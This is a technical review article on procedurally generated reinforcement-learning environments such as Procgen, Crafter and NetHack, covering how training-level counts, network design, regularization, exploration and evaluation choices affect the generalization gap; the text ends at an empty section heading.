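# Procedurally generated environments as laboratories for studying what reinforcement learning agents learn

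## What can an experimenter control in a procedurally generated environment?

A procedurally generated environment is a simulated world, usually a video game, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random seed instead of a designer making it by hand. The supply of levels is practically unlimited, so a researcher can train an agent on some of them and test it on others it has never seen. Reinforcement learning researchers began using these environments in the late 2010s, mainly to test whether their agents had learned to play a game or had only learned the levels they trained on. Others have since used them to study what a trained network represents about its game, and which goal an agent pursues when the rewarded goal and another goal no longer lead to the same behaviour. Three environments are common in this research: Procgen, a set of sixteen small arcade-style games; Crafter, a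 survival game similar to Minecraft; and the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets agents play a 1987 dungeon game known for its difficulty.

### How an agent learns and what its network contains

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, such as the current screen, picks an action, such as a jump, and gets a reward, a number that the task's designer has assigned to events like picking up a coin. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete play of the game. During training, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ just below 1, so that later rewards count less. A policy is a rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and a value function predicts the return still to come. An actor-critic agent has both a policy, called the actor, and a value function,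 called the critic. Training raises the probability of an action in similar situations if it brought more reward than the critic predicted, and lowers it if it brought less. Most experiments on these suites use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that alternates between playing and updating and limits how far one update can move the policy from the version that collected the data.

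*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible situations, the available actions and the rules for how one situation leads to the next. The task adds a reward, a starting point and a stopping rule. The same maze can be used for finding the exit or for patrolling the corridors, so a run that ends at the exit may fit more than one goal.

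When the observation is an image, the agent's network normally begins with a convolutional encoder. The encoder has layers of small filters that slide across the image, each responding wherever its pattern occurs, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Two common designs are Nature-CNN, which has three convolutional layers, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The encoder's activity for a given screen is the network's representation of that screen, which the actor and critic use as input. A feature is a direction or a channel (the output of one filter) in that representation that responds to one kind of thing, such as coins. To test whether the representation contains some quantity, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, researchers train a probe, a small model, to predict it from this activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the actor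 uses it.

### How a seed becomes a level

CoinRun, which later became the first of the Procgen games, is a simple example. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed this platform game for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

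Suppose the seed is 7. The program feeds 7 to a random number generator, which returns the same stream of numbers every time it starts from 7. The program first uses these numbers to pick a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The difficulty then influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. In the Procgen version, the program also uses the stream to choose the types of sections, the positions of crates, the types of obstacles, the artwork and the background. Seed 7 therefore always yields the same level, but levels from consecutive seeds are no more alike than levels from distant ones. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. An agent that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained on random seeds for 256 million time steps encountered only about two million different levels.

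Some things no seed can change. A jump works the same way everywhere, and the coin is always at the right-hand end.

### The contextual decision process

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe all such families of levels as contextual Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context c, which the environment samples from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. The context determines everything else about the level, including where things are, what they look like, and in principle also the physics and the reward. In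 CoinRun, the context is the seed. This formalism is still the usual one, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, start from it to extend procedural generation to a quite different kind of task.

For an experiment on generalization, the researcher draws a finite sample of contexts c₁, …, cₙ from p(c) and trains the agent on those n levels only. Testing uses fresh draws from the same p(c), with no further learning allowed. Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on level c. The generalization gap is then

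gap(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − 𝔼[R(π, c)], with c drawn afresh from p(c).

The generalization gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. One CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels solved about 99% of them and 80% of unseen ones, a gap of 19 points. A randomly drawn test level could also be a training level, but with 500 training levels among 4.3 billion seeds, the chance is about one in 8.6 million per draw. A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is skilled, because an agent that acts at random also has a gap near zero.

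### Why a fixed game cannot tell memory from skill

Before procedural generation became common, the standard test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. An Atari game starts in nearly the same way each time, and the same actions lead to nearly the same results. An agent that has memorized what to press at each point along a particular route can therefore earn the same return as one that recognizes enemies and dodges them, and the benchmark measures only the return. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter needs situations in which they would act differently, and a fixed game provides very few.

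In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) point out that Go-Explore, then the best method on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, memorized action sequences that led back to places it had already reached. This works only because the game responds identically each time. Researchers had tried to prevent memorization by adding noise, for example by starting the game at random points or sometimes repeating the agent's last action instead of the one it chose. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which these measures often failed.

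Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, imitated the Atari set-up by putting the levels of each Procgen game into one fixed order. The agent began every episode on the first level, moved on when it completed a level and went back to the start when it failed. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but shuffling the order at test time showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so they trained on very few levels as well as in a fixed order, and we cannot tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

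Random generation alone does not prevent memorization, so experimenters separate memory from skill by testing agents on levels held out from training. *Procgen Benchmark*, the software's page on Python's public package index (PyPI), gives randomization as the reason agents cannot memorize winning action sequences. That holds while the supply of levels is unlimited. But Procgen's games are deterministic within a level, so an agent trained on only one seed can memorize a winning sequence, just as it can in Atari games.

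### Four controls

The number of training levels is the easiest thing to change. Kirk and colleagues distinguish training on a single level, a small set, and all levels except those held out for testing. The smaller the set, the more an agent can gain by memorizing. They argue that when an agent trains on all but the held-out levels, testing it on new seeds rules out memorization but shows little else.

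An experimenter can also choose which properties vary. The survey sorts them into the state (the layout and the positions of objects), the observation (colours, backgrounds, camera angle), the dynamics (gravity, friction) and the reward. Of its 55 environments, 42 vary the state and 29 the observation, while only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Much of the imbalance arises because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a scene than to write an adjustable physics engine. "Training diversity" can refer to the number of levels or to the range of properties, and one can be high while the other is low. For example, ten thousand CoinRun levels that all have a black background provide no variety of background.

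An experimenter can also control correlation, the degree to which one property predicts another. In Leaper, a Procgen game about crossing a road and then a river, the generator makes the number of road lanes and the number of river lanes positively correlated, according to the appendices to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end earn practically the same return on every level the generator can build. Telling them apart requires changing the generator, because adding seeds only produces more levels with the coin at the end.

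An experimenter can also control how far the test distribution departs from the training distribution. The mildest test uses new seeds from the same generator. An out-of-distribution test changes the generator, and Kirk and colleagues use an example in their survey to show how such tests differ in difficulty. Suppose that in training either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test level with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A level with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues think standard methods are unlikely to work there, since nothing in training gives the agent a reason to respond correctly.

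These controls are hard to vary separately if the experimenter can change only the seed. Going from 500 levels to 5,000 adds layouts, enemy patterns and artwork all at once, so if an agent improves on held-out levels, the experimenter can't tell which of them helped. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that offer only seeds, and recommend generators that let researchers control some properties directly. Their objection is fair, and the same limitation explains why so many of the more informative experiments on these suites begin by rewriting the generator.

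### Procgen, Crafter and NetHack

| | Procgen | Crafter | NetHack Learning Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16 arcade-style games | One survival world with 22 achievements | One dungeon game, more than 50 floors deep |
| Observation | 64 × 64 colour image | 64 × 64 colour image | 21 × 79 grid of symbols, plus statistics and text |
| Actions | 15 | 17 | 93 |
| Number of training levels | Built-in option | Unlimited; a limit needs extra code | Adjustable through seeds |
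| Which properties vary | Options for artwork and difficulty; otherwise modified code | Mostly modified code | Options for the character; layout needs modified code or MiniHack |
| Correlations | Modified code | Modified code | Modified code or MiniHack |
| Test distribution | New seeds, artwork or difficulty; otherwise modified code | New worlds; otherwise mostly modified code | New seeds or characters; otherwise modified code or MiniHack |

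Procgen has two settings for the first control in the table, the number of training levels. One sets the lowest seed and the other sets the number of levels, so a start of 0 and a count of 500 give seeds 0 to 499 and leave every higher seed available for testing. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and 200 million time steps on the "hard" setting, or 200 levels and 25 million steps on "easy" for those with less computing power. Other options replace the backgrounds with plain black, restrict a game to one visual theme, or draw objects as single-coloured rectangles. Some games also have a "memory" variant, but in Maze it both enlarges the world and narrows the agent's view, so either change could cause a drop in return. To move the coin in CoinRun, a researcher has to edit the game's source code, though Procgen games often have fewer than 300 lines each.

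The generators also have bugs. In about 7% of Jumper levels, the character starts on top of an obstacle or the goal, and the episode ends after one action. The developers have left such bugs in place so that new results stay comparable with published ones.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a single game that generates a new world for every episode, so by default it has no fixed training set. Each world is 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters while gathering materials for better tools. Each of the 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, earns a reward of 1 the first time it occurs in an episode. The agent also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. The program derives each world's seed from an initial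 seed and the episode number. To train an agent on a fixed set of, say, 200 worlds, an experimenter must therefore write a little code that reuses chosen seeds, but doesn't have to change the generator. Changing what the worlds contain does require editing the generator, because its code includes the rules that put trees in forests and skeletons in caves. Crafter is convenient for studying representations because the software gives the researcher a labelled map of the world, the player's coordinates and the inventory counts. The agent receives only an image of its immediate surroundings with the inventory below them, so the researcher can use the map and the numbers directly as targets for a probe.

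In NetHack, the player must descend through the dungeon, fetch an amulet from the bottom and escape with it. Each floor is called a level in the game, but the unit for generalization experiments is the whole dungeon that one seed produces. Küttler and colleagues kept the game's rules and added control over its random numbers, so a researcher can train an agent on a restricted set of seeds and test it on others. Researchers can also choose the character from thirteen roles and five races, which have different abilities and starting equipment. For example, an agent can train as a monk and be tested as a tourist. The observations are symbols, so the agent does not have to learn to interpret images, but this makes the suite less suitable for studying visual features.

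Chance also plays a larger part than in Procgen. Virtual dice decide fights, so the same actions in the same dungeon can end differently if the rolls differ. StephenOman, a collaborator on the software, has proposed a change that gives the dungeon layout its own seed, which would let an experimenter keep the map fixed while combat stays random. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) argues that the full game makes it difficult to study one question in isolation, and introduces a framework for building custom tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules. MiniHack gives researchers finer control because they can specify a small dungeon from scratch and leave only chosen parts to the random generator.

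## How does the number of training levels change generalization?

The number of training levels is the simplest of these controls, and the 2018 CoinRun study varied it while keeping the rest of the experiment fixed. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million time steps, and each episode used a random level from the agent's own set. The researchers then averaged results over 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones. They ran the experiment five times with newly drawn sets, for both Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

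| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

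With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly every training level but only two thirds of unseen ones. IMPALA-CNN's gap between training and test success shrinks to 1.8 percentage points at 4,000 levels and to less than 1 point at 8,000. Nature-CNN's gap is still 1.7 points at 16,000 levels, and it shrinks partly because success on the training levels drops from 99% to 89%. Nature-CNN with 16,000 levels and IMPALA-CNN with 4,000 have nearly the same gap, but Nature-CNN fails on 12% of unseen levels and IMPALA-CNN on 4%.

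The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played two million of them. If the other agents played as many in total, an agent with 500 levels would have played each one roughly 4,000 times, and an agent with 4,000 levels about 500 times. Playing a level hundreds of times evidently does little harm to generalization if the set is large enough.

### How the numbers differ between games

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent has to search a larger level for several coins. With 100 training levels, it earned 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and the gap nearly closed at 6,400 levels. Closing the gap took far more levels in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and has to find its way through a maze up to 25 cells wide. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% of them but only 87% of unseen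 ones, and the gap did not disappear until 128,000. Both games require memory, so the researchers added a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. They suspected that this layer might generalize poorly, but the comparison with CoinRun can't show whether it does, because both the game and the network changed.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the experiment to all sixteen Procgen games, training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps on the hard setting. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. According to OpenAI's 2019 post announcing Procgen, agents begin to generalize with 500 to 1,000 levels.

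In many of the games, return on the training levels also rose once the set grew beyond a certain size. The same had happened earlier in CoinRun-Platforms, where training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. In supervised learning, by contrast, a model usually fits a larger training set less well. The developers suggest that a varied set works as a curriculum, in which easy levels provide early rewards and teach the agent things that help it on the hard ones. They also trained PPO on a single hard level in each of eight games, chosen so that random play would almost never earn a reward, and its average return after 200 million steps was zero. This result fits their explanation, but removing the easy levels from a large set would test it more directly.

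Running all these set sizes for every new algorithm would take too much computation, so the developers recommend a single size for each difficulty setting. Training on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor at the hard setting and about three at the easy setting. The developers chose 500 levels for the hard setting because agents begin to generalize at close to that number, which leaves a better algorithm plenty of room to improve. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a separate study of CoinRun, also trained agents on 500 levels and used an agent trained on unlimited levels as its gold standard.

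To average across games, researchers convert each return R to a normalized score, (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min). R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is what an agent earns if it trains with its screen blanked out. For CoinRun these are 10 and 5, so a return of 8 becomes 0.6. An agent that sees nothing therefore collects the coin in about half the levels. By comparison, the 67% in the first row of the table looks rather modest, especially since the 2018 version was significantly easier because it displayed the character's speed on the screen.

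### Cues that work only on the training levels

Agents trained on few levels generalize poorly partly because they can rely on image details that happen to correlate with reward in those levels. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a platform game with 47 training levels and 11 test levels, where reward comes from moving right. Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner, clouds and other scenery. These change as the character advances, so they indicate how far along a familiar level it is. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the full image. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average test reward rose from 1,052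 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. Runs typically differed by about 40.

To study this in isolation, Song and colleagues kept the underlying task identical in every level and varied only its appearance. If s is the true state and θ the level's seed, the agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, g_θ produces features specific to one level, and h combines the two. On a single level, a policy that is a weighted sum of its inputs can base a share α of its decision on f and the rest on g_θ. Every value of α leads to the same actions, so training doesn't favor f. On a new level, the part that relies on g_θ produces nonsense. In a one-step version of the task, ordinary gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, provably can't remove that part. Additional levels help because one set of weights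 must then suit every level's g_θ, while the weights on f remain correct throughout.

### Larger networks

Larger networks usually generalize better in these games, although one might expect them to memorize more. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that IMPALA-CNN beat Nature-CNN on unseen levels at every training set size, but the table shows a tie at 100 levels. A deeper and wider version of IMPALA-CNN did better still. In the Procgen experiments, Nature-CNN barely learned at all. The developers also multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN by 1, 2 and 4, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 1, 4 and 16. The wider networks learned faster and generalized better from 500 levels, although the gains were much larger in some games than in others.

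Song and colleagues tested whether larger networks memorize more by showing agents only the level-specific features g_θ, so they could succeed only by memorizing. On a simple control task, Nature-CNN could master 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could master 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA network could not master even 2. They suggest that the extra layers steer training towards solutions that hold across levels. I would not treat these limits as general, since IMPALA-CNN easily fit 100 levels of CoinRun. Size alone doesn't explain generalization either. When Song and colleagues trained sixteen network designs, most of them built for classifying photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels, almost all earned the full 10 points in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Three versions of the same design with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on the test.

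More recent work suggests that the arrangement of the parameters matters a good deal. IMPALA-CNN flattens its final feature maps into one long list of numbers for a dense layer that contains 84% of the network's weights. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) instead averaged each map into a single number. At double width, this cut the network from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million. Across all sixteen games on the easy setting, their largest network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. At double width, the two designs scored similarly on the training levels, so most of the benefit at that width was in generalization. Averaging discards much of the information about where on the screen something appears, and the improvement was greatest in games whose view doesn't follow the character.

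### Regularization and added randomness

If agents overfit to details, methods that reduce overfitting in supervised learning should help. Cobbe and colleagues tested several on IMPALA-CNN with 500 CoinRun levels. Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training, reduced the gap between training and test performance somewhat and worked best at a rate of 10%. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, reduced it more and worked best at a strength of 10⁻⁴. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer, also improved test performance, as did a form of data augmentation that covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours to discourage reliance on scenery. Combining augmentation, batch normalization and the L2 penalty was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

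Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour improved generalization more than any of these. The researchers either sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one (ε-greedy action selection) or increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for remaining unpredictable. Both methods helped by a similar amount. This ranking is uncertain because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps and those with the L2 penalty for 256 million. Still, the size of the improvement is surprising, given how often similar measures had failed in the earlier maze experiments.

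### Uncertainty about an unfamiliar level

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, offer a reason why some randomness might help. They argue that an agent with few training levels faces a problem that better visual features alone can't fully solve. In their example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo, either by reading a map or by looking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. It learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy there, and nothing in training rewards it for learning to look through the windows instead. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and it would do better to look through the windows unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly.

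A small calculation shows how much this can lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent must name the garment in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess and has at most 20 guesses. It has memorized all its training pictures, so it always names those garments correctly on its first guess. For a new picture, the evidence from training supports a 60% chance that the garment is a shirt, 30% that it is a coat and 10% that it is a dress.

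- If the agent always gives its best answer, "shirt", it is wrong 20 times in a row in 40% of cases, and loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average.
- If it remembers its guesses and works down the list, it loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points.
- If it has no memory, its best option is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It then loses about 1.7 points.

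All three strategies can be perfect on the training pictures, so training return can't be used to tell them apart. Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a standard learning algorithm, to train an agent on a task of this kind with 10,000 pictures of clothing. The agent repeated its wrong answers and scored worse on new pictures than a version that switched to random guesses after its first mistake.

The formal version uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. In the example, the agent sees the whole picture, which determines the answer, but it doesn't know the rule that connects pictures to answers, because many rules fit its training data. Let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true environment given the training data D. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in an environment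 M drawn from P(M | D), and the agent doesn't know which one. They prove that, if the prior beliefs are correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy at test time is therefore the best policy for a partially observable task, and such policies generally use memory or, if they have none, act partly at random. As the number of training levels grows, fewer rules fit the data, the uncertainty shrinks, and the ordinary best policy works well again.

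This only partly explains the CoinRun result. An entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere, but the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be in each situation. Ghosh and colleagues construct cases in which such general-purpose randomness performs arbitrarily badly.

Their own method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels and penalizes each for departing from the group. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Where the four disagree, this spreads probability over several actions. LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish, four games selected because earlier work had found large generalization gaps in them. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return declined during training and ended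 below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. A group of policies trained without the penalty also improved on PPO in Maze, so some of LEEP's advantage probably comes from averaging out the errors of individual networks.

### Seeing more of the same levels

An agent's experience depends on where it goes as well as on how many levels it has. An agent that quickly finds a good route through a level will spend the rest of its training on that route, and may do badly when a new level puts it somewhere else. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent always started training episodes in one corner, four steps from the goal, and was tested from a different corner, eight steps away. It earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.04 points for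 every other step, up to a limit of 250 steps, so an agent that never found the goal lost 10 points.

Jiang and colleagues compared an agent that explored with ε-greedy selection to one that added a bonus to actions it had rarely tried in a given square. Both soon played perfectly from the starting position used in training. Over 100 runs, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the test position, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely between runs. Both agents stored a separate value for every action in every square instead of using a neural network, so poor visual features can't explain the difference.

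For Procgen, the researchers developed EDE, a method that builds on QR-DQN, an algorithm that predicts the whole range of returns an action might bring. EDE trains several such predictors at once. If they disagree about an action, the agent has too little experience of it, and EDE encourages the agent to try it. If they agree that the result could vary widely, more experience won't help, since the variation may come from not knowing which level this is. Rewarding this second kind of uncertainty as well gave significantly worse test results. With 25 million steps on the easy setting, EDE achieved almost three times the median held-out score of QR-DQN and more than twice its interquartile mean (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters). Its plain average was about the same as that of IDAAC, then the best method built on PPO. In Crafter, replacing only the exploration method of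 an existing agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

The Procgen result is weaker evidence for the idea than the grid result, because better exploration also speeds up learning on the training levels, and that alone would raise the test score. Later attempts to separate the two effects have had mixed success. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) has the agent explore at the start of every episode before pursuing the reward. In a small task with four training levels, this agent and ordinary PPO ended with similar training returns, but the exploring agent did significantly better when the background had an unfamiliar colour. On Procgen, *Explore-Go* (2024) used up to 200 exploratory steps per episode and found an apparent improvement in only three of the sixteen games. In all three, other objects move on their own, so the situation changes even if the agent hardly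 moves. The paper suggests that its agent may not have explored very well, so the idea remains largely untested in the other thirteen games.

### Procgen results in 2025 and 2026

The easy protocol is still in regular use. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on the full range of easy levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the same seeds but tests on seeds 200 and above.

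Papers differ more in how they use the hard setting. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on eight of the games, using the recommended 500 levels but only 50 million steps. Trumpp and colleagues use 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. A higher score on "hard Procgen" could come from a better algorithm, twice as many levels or a longer run, so readers have to check the settings before comparing two papers.

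Some recent scores don't measure generalization. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard, and reports final returns on those same levels. That is reasonable for studying how well agents learn, but the scores don't belong in a ranking of held-out performance.

Researchers have also begun to use Procgen to test learning rules discovered by computer. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) automated the design of the rule by which an agent learns from experience. According to 2026 notes on the paper, the rule also worked on Procgen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it, and a second rule, discovered on a more diverse set of environments, was stronger still. For standard agents, though, 200 levels can still be far too few. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization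 Gap Measure?* (2026) questions how much reported gaps reveal. Its agents, trained on Heist for 25 million steps, earned 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on new ones, compared with 3.15 for random play.

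## What does a generalization gap measure?

Compared with the score for random play, the Heist returns above provide no evidence that any of the agents' skill carried over to new levels, though on their own they would suggest that nearly half of it did.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Abhisek Keshari argues that every reported gap needs a random floor, which is the return of an agent that chooses uniformly among Procgen's 15 actions on the same levels and under the same test procedure. Both the training and held-out levels need a floor, because one set may happen to be easier. In Heist, random play earned 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, so an agent that has learned nothing shows a gap of 0.39, though that is within the measurement error.

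The main experiment covered eight games on the easy setting. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Three used the standard IMPALA-CNN encoder, and three used a feature pyramid network (FPN), which combines feature maps from several depths of the same encoder. Each agent then played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels, under each of two rules for choosing actions.

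### Sampled and greedy evaluation

Under sampled evaluation, the agent draws each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, while under greedy evaluation it always takes the most probable action. The two rules produce almost the same play if the policy usually gives one action a probability of 95%, but they can produce very different play if it gives 30% to one action and 25% to another. The table shows average returns on held-out levels.

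| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, sampling scores five times the floor, while greedy play with the same networks falls below the floor in all six runs. In FruitBot, greedy play outscores sampling in all six runs. Because the two games differ in this way, no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other. A Heist level gives either 10 points or none, so scores convert directly into the share of levels completed, which is about 29% for the sampled policy, 32% for random play and 5% for the greedy policy.

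After a correction for testing eight games at once, the sampled policies in StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball are clearly above the floor. BigFish and BossFight remain unresolved because the two encoders scored so differently in those games. In Heist, the sampled policy can't be distinguished from chance, but six runs are too few to show that it performs at chance.

The rule for choosing actions also changes the gap. In Heist the gap is 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy play. The greedy agents earned 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on new ones, both far below random play, so their smaller gap is not evidence of better generalization.

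Keshari's preferred explanation for why a trained agent can do worse than random is that a greedy agent always takes the action it rates highest, even when the margin is small and the preference arbitrary. If such an agent walks into a wall, it may keep doing so until the episode ends, whereas a random agent would eventually move away and perhaps find the goal. Ghosh and colleagues' clothing agent failed in much the same way, by repeating the same wrong answer. Keshari did not test this explanation directly, but did test a rival one that depends on Procgen's buttons.

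### Fifteen buttons, four to eleven effects

In most Procgen games, some of the 15 buttons do nothing or duplicate others. To count the distinct effects, Keshari collected 400 situations per game from random play, tried every button from a copy of each one, and compared the screens and rewards over the next few steps. The count ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot. BigFish had 9, which fits the description in *Explore-Go* that the fish can swim in eight directions and the remaining buttons have no effect.

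Duplicate buttons affect greedy evaluation because they divide the probability of a single effect. Suppose a Miner policy gives 18% to each of three buttons that move left and 30% to one that moves up. Moving left has a total probability of 54%, but a greedy agent moves up. Keshari therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before picking the top one. This changed the effect chosen on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, yet held-out returns stayed below the floor, at 0.47 and 0.08. Duplicate buttons are therefore probably not the main cause of the low returns. The test is imprecise, though, because merging buttons also lowered StarPilot's return from 17.89 to 14.70. Some buttons that looked equivalent in random play may differ in the situations a trained agent reaches.

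Redundant buttons also distort a common measure of whether training has finished. The entropy of a policy, −Σ p ln p over its action probabilities, is 0 when one action is certain and ln 15, about 2.71, when all 15 are equally likely. An agent that is certain to move left but spreads its choice evenly over three left buttons has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, so high entropy late in training doesn't always mean that the agent has failed to learn. In Keshari's agents, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choosing among buttons with the same effect. The policy for Miner had 77% of the maximum entropy and still scored five times the floor. Under cut-offs that Keshari chose, six of the eight games had raw entropy high enough to be marked doubtful, but in four of those six the sampled policy was clearly better than chance.

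### What twelve codebases do

If the rule for choosing actions matters this much, papers should state it. Keshari examined the published code behind twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their actor-critic agents. In nine of these, the evaluation code doesn't make that choice explicitly. Three inherit it from a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step of the training loop. Those six also report a running average over recent episodes played during training, so each reported score combines results from several successive versions of the policy instead of one finished agent.

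This doesn't make the published numbers wrong, because sampling tests the policy that PPO trained, and each project measured its training and test returns the same way. But anyone who re-tests such an agent greedily and compares the results may find a large difference, as in Miner, and have no way of knowing why.

The choice of test levels can mislead in a similar way. Unless the user sets a seed, Procgen picks evaluation levels at random, so two tests of the same network use different sets of levels. Keshari compared the two encoders' held-out returns in Heist after 25 million steps on each of three fixed sets. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the encoders were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. With only one randomly chosen set, chance would have decided whether the difference met the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

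### Weak agents and stalled training

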